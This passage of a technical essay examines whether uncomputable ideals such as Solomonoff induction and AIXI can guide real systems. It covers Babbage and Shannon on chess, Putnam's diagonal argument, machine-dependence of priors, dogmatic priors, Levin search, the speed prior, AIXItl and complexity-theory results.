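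Soares offers one piece of evidence that a general theory can help anyway. He reports that DeepMind's founders named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to work on general intelligence. This suggests that the theory encouraged people to start. It is weaker evidence that the theory showed them what to build, and Legg was himself one of the founders.

### What Babbage knew

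Yudkowsky's dialogue puts about a century between Poe's confusion and Shannon's understanding. Babbage had made much of that progress by 1864. That July, *The Metaphysics of an Automaton* in The Spectator discussed his claim that machines could, in principle, play every game of skill.

Babbage reasoned that whatever the opponent does, the result is another position. A machine that could choose the right move in any position would therefore win whenever a win was possible. It would check whether it could win at once, then check whether the opponent threatened to win, and then look further ahead. Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, and calculated that it could represent more combinations than chess would require. This was enough to answer Poe, but it fell short of Shannon's procedure because Babbage did not explain how to work back from the ends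 of all possible games.

Part of Poe's worry did trouble Babbage. If two moves were equally good, the machine had no way to choose between them and might try to make both. His remedy was to have it count the games it had won, and play one move if the number was even and the other if it was odd. The Spectator's writer thought such cases marked where machinery ends and free choice begins.

Before reaching these conclusions, Babbage had asked many people whether a machine could play games of skill. Some with mathematical training already accepted that it was possible in principle, but denied that anyone could build such a machine, because even simple games have so many combinations. After Babbage, the lack of a working computer held back computer chess at least as much as conceptual confusion did.

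Poe also made a less famous mistake, almost the opposite of the first. He took the Turk's occasional losses as evidence that it was not a machine, arguing that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending that principle would let it win every game. But chess programs kept losing to strong players for decades after Shannon published the principle. Poe had treated finding the principle as the whole difficulty. Anyone who expects a practical system to follow easily from Solomonoff induction makes the same mistake, though Yudkowsky says explicitly that he does not expect this.

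### A finite tree and an infinite sum

One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue found the comparison between Shannon and Solomonoff "fishy". Perfect chess by Shannon's method would take an enormous but finite amount of computation, and the depth-limited version can run on real machines. A person could even evaluate the 1,000 or so positions one move ahead for each side by hand, in about 17 hours at a minute each. The resulting play would be poor, but it would still refute Poe. No possible machine could carry out Solomonoff's method, so a sceptic who doubts that a machine could reason about the world has a reply that Poe did not have.

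Yudkowsky's dialogue defines a hypercomputer as an ideal computer that can run any finite computation immediately. Such a machine would finish Shannon's chess search at once, but it could never finish calculating Solomonoff's predictions, because they are only limit-computable.

The same reader proposed dividing progress on a problem into stages: having no idea how to solve it, then finding methods that need infinite computation, a finite but astronomical amount, a computer as large as the universe, a machine some orders of magnitude beyond present ones, and finally a machine people can buy. Each advance may take about as much insight as any other. Solomonoff made only the first of these advances. Shannon made most of them for chess in a single paper, so the 47 years after 1950 are a poor guide to how long the rest will take for general intelligence. One of Yudkowsky's characters similarly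 concedes that Solomonoff induction "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is".

### Chess and driving a car

Hutter opened the 2003 paper on AIXI by saying that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play chess optimally, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because it is hard even to define those problems. A search needs a definition of its goal, and the rules of chess had supplied one long before Shannon. Poe already knew what it meant to win. According to Yudkowsky's dialogue, Shannon could "trivially see" how a large enough computer would play perfectly.

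Defining general intelligence is a large part of the work, and Hutter offered AIXI as a candidate definition. The ideal therefore has a more important role here than it had in chess, where checkmate already defined success. It is also easier to dispute, and people do object that maximising reward misses something about intelligence.

AIXI also leaves the agent's goal for someone else to define. Hutter says that people usually know neither the environment an agent will operate in nor the exact goal it should pursue. The universal prior deals with the unknown environment, but the goal has to come from outside, as a reward in each cycle. Before AIXI could drive a car, someone would have to decide how many points to deduct for arriving late and for frightening a cyclist. Soares's diamond problem arises from the same gap, since people can state the goal in plain words but cannot turn it into a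 score.

The known rules of chess also let a program look ahead, because they determine exactly what position each move will produce. A driver has no such rules for the behaviour of other drivers. AIXI would have to infer the rules from experience while it planned.

### Many series for π

A critic of ideals like AIXI has objected to the idea that a practical method works because it approximates a perfect one. The objection uses formulas for π. One of them is

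π = 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …

The sum approaches π, but very slowly. After ten terms it is about 3.04. It takes about 3.75 million terms to get closer than the fraction 355/113, which is correct to six decimal places. The mathematician Leonhard Euler used a pair of series instead:

π = 4 × (1/2 − 1/(3 × 2³) + 1/(5 × 2⁵) − …) + 4 × (1/3 − 1/(3 × 3³) + 1/(5 × 3⁵) − …)

Sandifer (2009) explains that each term in these series is less than a quarter of the one before. Ten terms from each are enough to give a more accurate value than 355/113.

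Stopping either formula early gives a truncated version of something that equals π exactly, so this cannot explain why one works well and the other badly. How quickly each formula approaches π depends on how fast its terms shrink. Similarly, calling a program a truncated version of Solomonoff induction gives no reason to expect good predictions from it.

The objection applies within chess too. A program could follow complete games to the end in a fixed order and play the best move it has found when its time runs out. With unlimited time, it would play perfectly. At one line per microsecond, it would examine 3.6 billion lines in an hour. But at 30 moves per position, the last seven half-moves of a single game allow about 22 billion variations. After an hour, the program would still be varying the end of one long game and would not have considered any alternative to its first move. Both this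 program and Shannon's depth-limited one cut short the same ideal search, but only Shannon's is useful.

Defenders reply that Shannon's version did work, even though it came from a procedure nobody could run. Some add that the more general a problem is, the less special structure a solver can exploit, so a solution to the most general problems may have to resemble brute-force search.

The success of depth-limited search is evidence that an ideal can suggest a method worth trying, but that success depended on features of chess. In a game whose wins and losses are distributed at random, the same method can play worse the deeper it searches. Researchers had to find out by experiment whether deeper search improved play in chess, and they would also have to test any truncated version of Solomonoff induction by experiment.

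Euler's series also support the case for theory. Both formulas for π come from one general series for the arctangent, the function that turns a slope into an angle. The slow formula uses a slope of 1, and Euler's uses slopes of 1/2 and 1/3. Someone who understood the general series could look for a faster way to use it, much as the inventors of alpha-beta found a faster way to calculate a minimax value. Solomonoff induction would need a similar improvement, and its theorems don't guarantee that one exists.

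### Systems built without an unbounded solution

Designers built neural networks that recognise images and hold conversations without first devising a perfect procedure for an unlimited computer and then scaling it down. The lecture notes *AIXI and universal intelligence* state that large language models and deep reinforcement learning do not directly approximate AIXI. According to the notes, AIXI may be an upper bound that practical systems fall short of, or it may be the wrong abstraction, because real intelligence has to exploit the structure of particular domains. *Against strong bayesianism* is closer to the second view, and criticises the idea that an ideal of Bayesian rationality should shape how people think about less capable agents, including artificial ones.

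Whichever interpretation is right, engineers reached these abilities without starting from the ideal. This refutes the claim that they had to start there.

A defender could answer that the unbounded solution came first anyway, but this answer makes the claim nearly empty. Soares already counted vision and language as solvable by brute force in 2015, when practical language systems were still weak, so the order of events fits the argument. But if one recipe for learning from a score counts as the unbounded solution to every task that has a score, engineers who have never heard of it satisfy the requirement without doing anything.

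A better answer is that these engineers were never as confused as Poe. They trained language models to predict the next piece of a text and measured the errors by log loss. They knew how to solve the training problem in principle, because with unlimited computing power one could try every setting of a network's adjustable numbers and keep the best. They could not derive from this that a network trained this way would also answer questions or write programs, and discovered it by building such networks.

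Soares thought that researchers could have got "quite far" with neural networks even without a formal understanding of probability, but would have had more trouble making their systems reliable. The history of probability supports the first part of this view. Soares cites the axioms of probability that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933 as a success for foundational work, but life insurance grew without them. Babbage's 1826 book on life insurance included a mortality table that the most successful German insurers adopted, and by 1860 German companies insured about 260,000 lives.

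For the second part, Soares describes an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of producing its own. The circuit passed its test, but would have failed in a room without other computers. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed the problem.

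Soares wants enough theory to foresee such surprises before anyone switches on a machine more capable than people, because trial and error would then be too dangerous. Chess offers little evidence on whether an unbounded solution would provide that foresight, because chess programmers could rely on trial and error, losing a game when their program blundered and then adjusting the evaluation function.

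## In what sense can a real program approximate an uncomputable ideal?

More computing time brings a chess program closer to completing a search that it could in principle finish. No computer could finish Solomonoff induction, so anyone who wants real programs to approximate it has to explain what coming closer would mean and why closer would be better.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted formal rules for learning from experience. Putnam held that a universal rule should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. No rule meets both conditions, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof of this.

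For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence that the predictor predicts badly at every step. The program runs the predictor on the bits so far and adds whichever next bit was assigned the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 50%, so it incurs at least 1 bit of log loss at every step. Another predictor that follows the same procedure as the program predicts every bit with certainty and incurs no loss.

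Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting from frequencies, shows how simple the sequence can be. After n bits, of which k were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. At the start this is 1/2, a tie, so the recipe writes 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the recipe writes 1. This produces another tie, and the recipe writes 0 again. The result is 010101…, the sequence that Turing's first example machine printed. However long the alternation lasts, Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.

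A programmer could add a check for alternation. But the improved predictor would be computable too, and the recipe would produce a different sequence that defeats it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the rival takes only about as long to run as the predictor it beats. Adding many such rivals to the predictor slows it down drastically, and there is still another rival that it doesn't include.

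A computable predictor cannot be guaranteed to succeed on every computable pattern. It may still do very well in practice, because real data need not resemble its diagonal sequence, which is constructed to make its predictions fail.

The same argument proves that Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If the predictor were computable, some program, say, 50 bits long, would print its diagonal sequence. The universal prior would then give every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−50). But the predictor gives each bit of the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so the first 51 bits have a probability of at most 2^(−51), which is a contradiction.

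### How Solomonoff and Levin weakened computability

The obvious universal predictor is an average over all computable predictors. No program can calculate it, because no program can list exactly those predictors. It would have to exclude every program that sometimes runs forever without answering. Solomonoff's solution, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, was to include those programs too.

Functions on whole numbers show why this helps. Suppose a program could list exactly the computable functions that always give an answer: f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always gives an answer, so it must be on the list, say as f₇. But then g(7) would equal g(7) + 1, which is impossible, so no program can produce this list. If the list may include functions that sometimes give no answer, the contradiction disappears, because g(7) can be undefined. A program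 can produce this longer list by going through all possible programs.

Using the longer list gives predictors a weaker kind of probability. Some programs print the data so far and then nothing more, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. A computer can also approximate M(x), the prior probability of a string x, only from below, and nobody knows how far the current estimate is from the true value.

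In return, the average over this larger class belongs to the class itself. Putnam's recipe no longer works against M, because the recipe requires knowing that a probability is at most 1/2, and a total that is 0.3 now may later pass 0.5.

However, a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, M(x1)/M(x), and Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approach this ratio from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. If a program could do this, we could write 1s until its rising estimate for another 1 passed 50%, which must happen eventually because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern. We could then write a 0, return to writing 1s until the estimate passed 50% again, write another 0, and so on. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each at a point where the predictor gives 1 a probability above 50%. But Solomonoff's predictor must converge to the right answer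 on every computable sequence, so the program cannot exist.

The predictions are therefore only limit-computable. A small example, again with invented lengths, shows what this means for someone waiting for an answer. A computer is looking for programs that fit the data and finds three:

| Time | Program found | Its prediction | Current probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 bits | 0 | 100% |
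| 1 hour | 7 bits | 1 | 20% |
| 1 year | 5 bits | 0 | 81% |

If no other program fits, 81% is the correct value, and the guess after an hour was further from it than the guess after a minute. Someone looking only at the later guess could not have known that it was worse.

Leike and Hutter call such a procedure an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any time and take its current answer. They consider an ideal useless if no computer can approach it even in this way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI, as it is usually defined, fails this test because it is not limit-computable. If two actions have exactly the same value, for instance, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing forever. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

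Sterkenburg doubts that even limit-computability is enough, because a real predictor has to stop and answer. If a program can compute when to stop, the procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe defeats it. Otherwise, no real program can carry out the method.

### Two machines that disagree

The universal prior also depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. In the earlier example, the data were 010101, and a 5-bit program that repeats 01 outweighed a 9-bit program that switches to 1s. On that machine, which we can call A, the probability that the next bit is 0 is about 94%.

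Machine B works like A, except that it swaps these two programs. On B, the 5-bit program prints 010101 and then 1s, and the 9-bit program repeats 01. B can run everything that A can, so it is also universal, but it gives 1 a probability of about 94%.

If the next bit is 0, it rules out B's shorter program, and the two machines agree from then on. By that point, B has lost exactly 4 bits more than A, which is the difference in length between the programs. A designer could build a machine on which the alternating pattern needs a million-bit program, and the extra loss could come close to a million bits.

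The usual reply is that such differences fade. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs with the help of a translator, so its prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other prior gives. It follows, by a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics, that if the data come from a computable source, the predictions of any two universal machines converge with probability 1. (As Sterkenburg notes, there are still sequences on which two such predictors never come to agree, though these are uncomputable.)

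*Realism about the external world* (2026) restricts the theory's predictions to those that hold for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine, but it has a serious drawback for anyone who has to act on a forecast, because the theory may not give one. In the example above, it would make no prediction for the seventh bit.

### How a bad machine can ruin AIXI

A bad choice of universal Turing machine adds only a limited amount to a predictor's log loss, but an agent may never recover from one. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. They scale rewards so that an agent's average reward lies between 0 and 1.

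1. Choose any policy (a rule for acting) that a program can carry out, such as "always press the left button".
2. Define a special environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero for ever.
3. Give this environment a prior weight of 1/2, and multiply all the usual weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

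Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a universal prior. While the agent follows the policy, the special environment and the usual mixture produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. The special environment keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the weight, about 99%. Departing from the policy yields no reward there and at most 1 elsewhere, so the expected reward for departing is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is more than 0.01.

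A small enough ε keeps AIXI following the policy for as long as one likes. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has a universal prior that makes it the only optimal one throughout that lifetime. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets a third of the bits right, AIXI with that prior will too, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin.

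The distortion is small for a predictor. With ε at 0.01, the usual weights shrink by a factor of 200, which would add less than 8 bits to its total loss. But a predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecast, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI still learns to predict what happens when it presses the left button, but it never presses the right one and so never learns what that does.

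The result also weakens AIXI as a standard for measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward under the universal prior, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent possible. But with some choices of the universal machine that defines the prior, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as AIXI. An AIXI built on one machine can also score close to the minimum when the score is based on another.

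More exploration would help. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average reward approaches the best possible average whichever machine it uses. To do this, it must sometimes try actions it rates as very likely to be damaging or dangerous. A commenter in the forum discussion *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad* suggests a long learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try other things. The operator would need to know which things were safe to try, and that knowledge would have to come from outside the theory.

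### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that the predictions converge. When critics object that nobody can compute the predictions, defenders reply that computers can approximate them. According to the philosopher Sven Neth, whose 2023 argument Sterkenburg summarises, defenders cannot give both answers at once.

Machines A and B show why. Suppose a designer limits both predictors to programs of at most 8 bits and has them forecast 50% when no program fits the data. The program that repeats 01 takes 5 bits on A, which is within the limit, but 9 bits on B, where it is excluded. If the data keep alternating, the unlimited predictors agree after the seventh bit. The limited ones never agree, because A predicts every later bit correctly with certainty while B keeps forecasting 50%.

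A limit of 9 bits would solve the problem in this case, but no limit solves it in general. The convergence theorem requires the two predictors to give zero probability to exactly the same events. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives zero probability to some infinite computable sequence, and that sequence may differ between two approximations. The choice of machine may then affect their predictions forever. Guaranteed convergence therefore requires uncomputable predictors.

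One solution would be to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. They would converge, but only because the designer had assumed in advance that certain computable patterns would never occur, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another solution would be to say that the agent's real beliefs are the uncomputable ones and that its program only approximates them, as a pocket calculator approximates π. But it is hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine if a computable prior explains everything the machine does.

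The dilemma is not a problem for designers who are willing to pick a sensible machine and cover only a limited range of patterns. But they cannot then defend their choice by saying that it makes no difference in the long run.

### Sterkenburg's objection

Researchers still propose uncomputable ideals as standards for real systems. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) offer a new one, derived from AIXI, as a potential "gold standard" for agents that learn among other agents. Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal has almost no content, because every computable predictor already approximates it for some choice of universal machine.

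A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain every day, whatever the weather has been, can count as an approximation of a Solomonoff predictor if the universal machine that defines the predictor is chosen to suit. Suppose the machine runs the forecaster's rule when its input begins with 0. When the input begins with a 1 followed by 999 zeros, it runs whatever program comes next, as an ordinary universal machine would. The machine is therefore universal and defines a Solomonoff predictor. But if inputs are limited to 1,000 bits, the only program it can run is the forecaster's rule, so the forecaster is approximating the ideal. A higher limit would bring the approximation closer. One could build a similar machine for any other method.

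Describing a field's progress as an approach to Solomonoff's ideal is not very informative, because the description would fit whatever the field had done. Sterkenburg applies this point to neural networks in particular. As advice, the ideal leaves open which of the infinitely many universal machines to use and which approximations are better in the short run. The theory justifies all of its predictors by their success on every computable pattern, which no computable approximation achieves. Sterkenburg thinks the only suggestion left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and questions whether all the mathematics was needed for that.

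Sterkenburg would rather have designers examine their system's inductive bias, the assumptions that make it prefer some explanations to others that fit equally well. An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows that no learner can do without one. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range, and it is known to leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion functions fit these facts, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible values for 0. Someone who treats them all as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the value for 0. Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, but that preference does not come from the data.

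### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that nobody would use the rain forecaster's machine. Ordinary programming languages have short programs for simple patterns, and a translator from one language to another is not very long. If some machines are unnatural, the theory could exclude them.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, based on the idea that a natural machine should be easy for other machines to simulate. Müller considered a process that hops at random from machine to machine, and is more likely to move to a machine that the current one can simulate with a short program. If the hopping settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent on each machine would measure how natural it is, but Müller proved that no such pattern exists.

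One could instead require short translators to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose that machine. Short translators would not protect an agent either, because a slight change in the prior is enough to make AIXI dogmatic.

Averaging over all universal machines still involves a choice of machine. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) defines a predictor that weights every universal machine and averages their priors, and proves that the priors this can produce are exactly the universal priors of single machines. Choosing the weights is therefore equivalent to choosing a machine. The construction does show how data can improve the choice, because updating the weights on examples has the same effect as switching to a machine that suits those examples better.

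Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite both Neth and Sterkenburg, measure how accessible a piece of information is to someone who already has other information, rather than seeking absolute simplicity. For example, the shortest message that conveys the text of *Hamlet* depends on what the recipient has. It could be the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just the title if the recipient knows the play. In their version of Solomonoff induction, the universal machine can consult all the background information available, such as a copy of the web. If a designer has access to a better machine, that background includes its description, which a short program can find and use.

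A newly proved bound on log loss limits the universal predictor's total loss to at most a rival's total loss, plus a constant, plus the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the background does not. A rival whose code includes next year's football results will predict them better, but nobody can write that program today. The new bound can also be much tighter than the old one. If a rival's code contains a billion random bits unrelated to the data, the old bound allows a billion bits of extra loss, while the new one allows very few.

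For prediction, this is the best available answer to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary, because a designer's knowledge largely determines that choice. Designers with different knowledge will still start from different priors. The theorem is about prediction, so it doesn't protect agents against dogmatic priors. The improved predictor is also still uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any computable predictor can do infinitely worse than some other predictor. They suggest that general AI systems could still aim for the bound against specialised methods that need much less computation than the general systems.

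### When closer is better

Philosophers have a similar debate about human reasoning. Ideal epistemology studies what a perfectly rational thinker would believe, ignoring human limits. Some of its standards are impossible to meet, such as knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Jennifer Rose Carr defends this kind of study and distinguishes its evaluations from those that take human limits into account. A standard can be useful for judging beliefs even if it would be unfair to blame anyone for falling short of it. Similarly, Solomonoff's predictor could be a standard for judging programs without being a design for programmers to follow.

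Ranking programs by such a standard requires a measure of how far each falls short and a reason to prefer a smaller distance. The philosopher Julia Staffel has developed an account of this kind for probabilities that break the rules of probability theory. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain also 60%. One can score these probabilities by adding up their squared differences from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. The total is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lowering both probabilities to 55% reduces the total to 0.505, and lowering both to 50%, which satisfies the rules, reduces it to 0.50, so each step towards the ideal improves the score in either case.

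However, an approximation is sure to help only if it moves toward the ideal in the right direction. Probabilities of 30% for rain and 70% for no rain also satisfy the rules, but if it rains they score 0.98, much worse than the original pair.

Solomonoff induction offers no comparable route. Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction, so nobody can be sure of moving straight towards it. Even a program that does move closer to the ideal can predict the next bit less well, as happens when the ideal predictor gives 0 a probability of 94% and the next bit is 1.

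*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues more generally that one has to check whether findings about ideal reasoners also hold in less than ideal conditions. In economics, the theory of the second best describes a related problem. When one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others can make the outcome worse. This happens in the games where deeper search leads to worse moves, because the program gets closer to full search but still relies on faulty evaluations.

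One definition of "closer" does come with a guarantee. We fix a universal machine, limit the length and running time of programs, and average over all the predictors within those limits, using the usual weights. The one-line proof of Solomonoff's bound still works, because the average is still a sum of positive terms. No predictor within the limits can beat the average by more than its own length in bits. Raising the limits adds predictors without removing any, and the existing bounds still hold. With the machine fixed, methods no longer all count equally as approximations.

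This guarantee depends little on Solomonoff's specific method. It holds for a weighted average of any list of predictors, including one drawn up by a meteorologist. The choice of machine still determines which predictors enter the average first. The guarantee also covers only predictors that the program has time to run. The rival from Putnam's recipe has to run the whole average to contradict it, so it is always too slow to be included, however high the time limit.

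## How much computation would a bounded version of the ideal need?

A computer can average over all programs within fixed limits on length and running time, but the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, programs of 100 bits, which is only about as long as 12 characters of ordinary text. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would take about 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. A machine a million times faster would finish in about two weeks, but it would also need about 40,000 years if the programs were 20 bits longer.

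Theorists have devised better ways of dividing time among programs and proved that some of them are optimal in a certain sense. Each still requires an enormous amount of computation in some part of the procedure.

### Levin search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Levin search, as described in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002), runs all programs in parallel, giving each ℓ-bit program a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct one. If some ℓ-bit program can find a solution and check it in t steps, Levin search needs at most 2^ℓ × t steps, even if nobody knows in advance which program that is.

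Suppose the best program takes 1,000 steps. If it is 20 bits long, Levin search needs about a billion steps, or one second on an ordinary computer. If it is 60 bits long, the same computer needs more than 36,000 years. Theorists call the multiplier 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, a constant because it does not depend on the size of the number to be factored.

For prediction, Levin search looks for a program that reproduces the data. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes a version that works in rounds. Each program gets time in proportion to its prior probability, and the total time doubles each round. Because every round ends, programs that run forever can't stall the search. But this method finds a single program rather than computing Solomonoff's weighted average. Levin search also cannot handle reinforcement learning, where there is no quick way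 to check that an action was the best.

### The speed prior

The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not its running time. In 2002, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which penalises both. It uses rounds like those of Levin search, with later rounds counting for less. A program gains weight from every round in which it has enough time to print the data. An ℓ-bit program that needs t steps gets a total weight of roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t.

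Suppose a 5-bit program prints the data in a million steps and a 9-bit program prints them in ten. The universal prior favours the 5-bit program by 16 to 1, while the speed prior favours the 9-bit program by about 390 to 1.

Later rounds can add only a small amount of weight, and we can calculate an upper limit on it. A computer can therefore stop once its prediction is accurate enough, which is impossible with Solomonoff's predictor. But if an ℓ-bit program prints the data in t steps, the calculation may take around 4^ℓ × t steps. For a 50-bit program, 4^ℓ is again 1.3 × 10^30.

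Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that the speed prior learns to predict every sequence that some program can print in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the speed prior. By Putnam's argument, no polynomial-time predictor could learn to predict all of these sequences.

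### AIXItl

Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program receives the history so far and outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

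Hutter proved that AIXItl is superior to any other agent within the limits t and l, by a measure based on these provable estimates. An excellent agent does not count if it lacks a short enough proof. After an initial search for proofs, AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle, so it outdoes agents that use t steps by using 2^l times as many. If l is 8,000 bits, enough for a program of 1,000 characters, that factor is about 10^2408. The theorem does not cover rivals with the same computing time as AIXItl. The agents that researchers have run use much smaller classes of models.

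### The fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

In Levin search, the huge constant multiplies the running time. Hutter's 2002 paper presents an algorithm in which the largest constant is only added. Its input is an exact specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and the particular case to solve. Three processes run side by side:

1. One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program solves the same problem within a stated time bound.
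2. Another process, also with 10%, calculates what those bounds are for the case at hand.
3. The last process, with 80%, runs the program that has the lowest bound so far. It starts again with twice as many steps whenever it runs out, and switches if a better program has turned up.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the bound on p's running time in case x, and d and c do not depend on x. This holds even if nobody has discovered p. For example, the standard way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. If a much faster method exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm will be at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices.

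The constants d and c determine what counts as "large enough", and both can be enormous. The constant d is 40 × 2^(combined length of p and its bound), and c is at least 40 × 2^(length of the proof). A 1,000-bit proof would fit into two lines of text, yet it makes c more than 10^302 steps.

An algorithm that counted to 10^302 before every task and then ran the best program would have a similar guarantee. Such guarantees are about what happens as problems grow without limit, and no computer will ever be given a problem so large that 10^302 extra steps make no difference. Hutter acknowledges this, warning that even 10^42 counts as a constant in the usual notation.

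A discovery of October 2026 has the same limitation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions on up to three variables each. The exponential time hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps, for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, a general 3-SAT problem would need about 2^8,600,000,000 variables, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

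### Could a cleverer method avoid the search?

In chess, alpha-beta pruning can halve the exponent in the number of positions a search must examine. Nobody knows how to do this for programs in general on an ordinary computer, though halving the exponent here, from 2^100 to 2^50, would cut the running time from 40,000 years to about a millisecond.

The saving would be much greater if a fast algorithm could answer questions such as "Is there a program of at most 100 bits that starts with 0 and prints these data within a million steps?" One could then find the program one bit at a time, with about 100 questions instead of 2^100 trials. *The program is still there* (2026) uses this method to show that the search takes only polynomial time if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

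Most theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as an assumption after the October results. The new 3-SAT algorithms take about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. This running time is consistent with an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the older one, with slightly weaker bounds. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have found a simpler proof of the refutation, so it looks secure.

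The new algorithms help little with program search. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends them to any machine that can guess and then check its guess. Such a machine could guess a 100-bit program and run it for a million steps. But the simulation's running time depends on the million steps, not the 100 guessed bits, so trying every program would still be much faster.

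### Prediction and cryptography

Cryptography requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert even for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also establish P ≠ NP. The October results do not rule them out, because a one-way function only has to take more than polynomial time to invert.

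If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. These are fast programs that expand a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator has 5,000 bits of code and a 256-bit key. Solomonoff's predictor would lose only a little more than 5,256 bits in total, however long the output, because the code and key specify all of it. An efficient predictor would lose about a million bits on the first million, because predicting noticeably better than chance would distinguish the string from coin tosses.

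Settling for a longer program would not help. *The program is still there* proves that if one-way functions exist, there are strings of N bits that each have a fast program of about √N bits, although no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even one of N/2 bits. For a string of a million bits, that means a program of roughly 1,000 bits exists while one of 500,000 is out of reach. (The theorem is about large N, so these figures only show the scale.)

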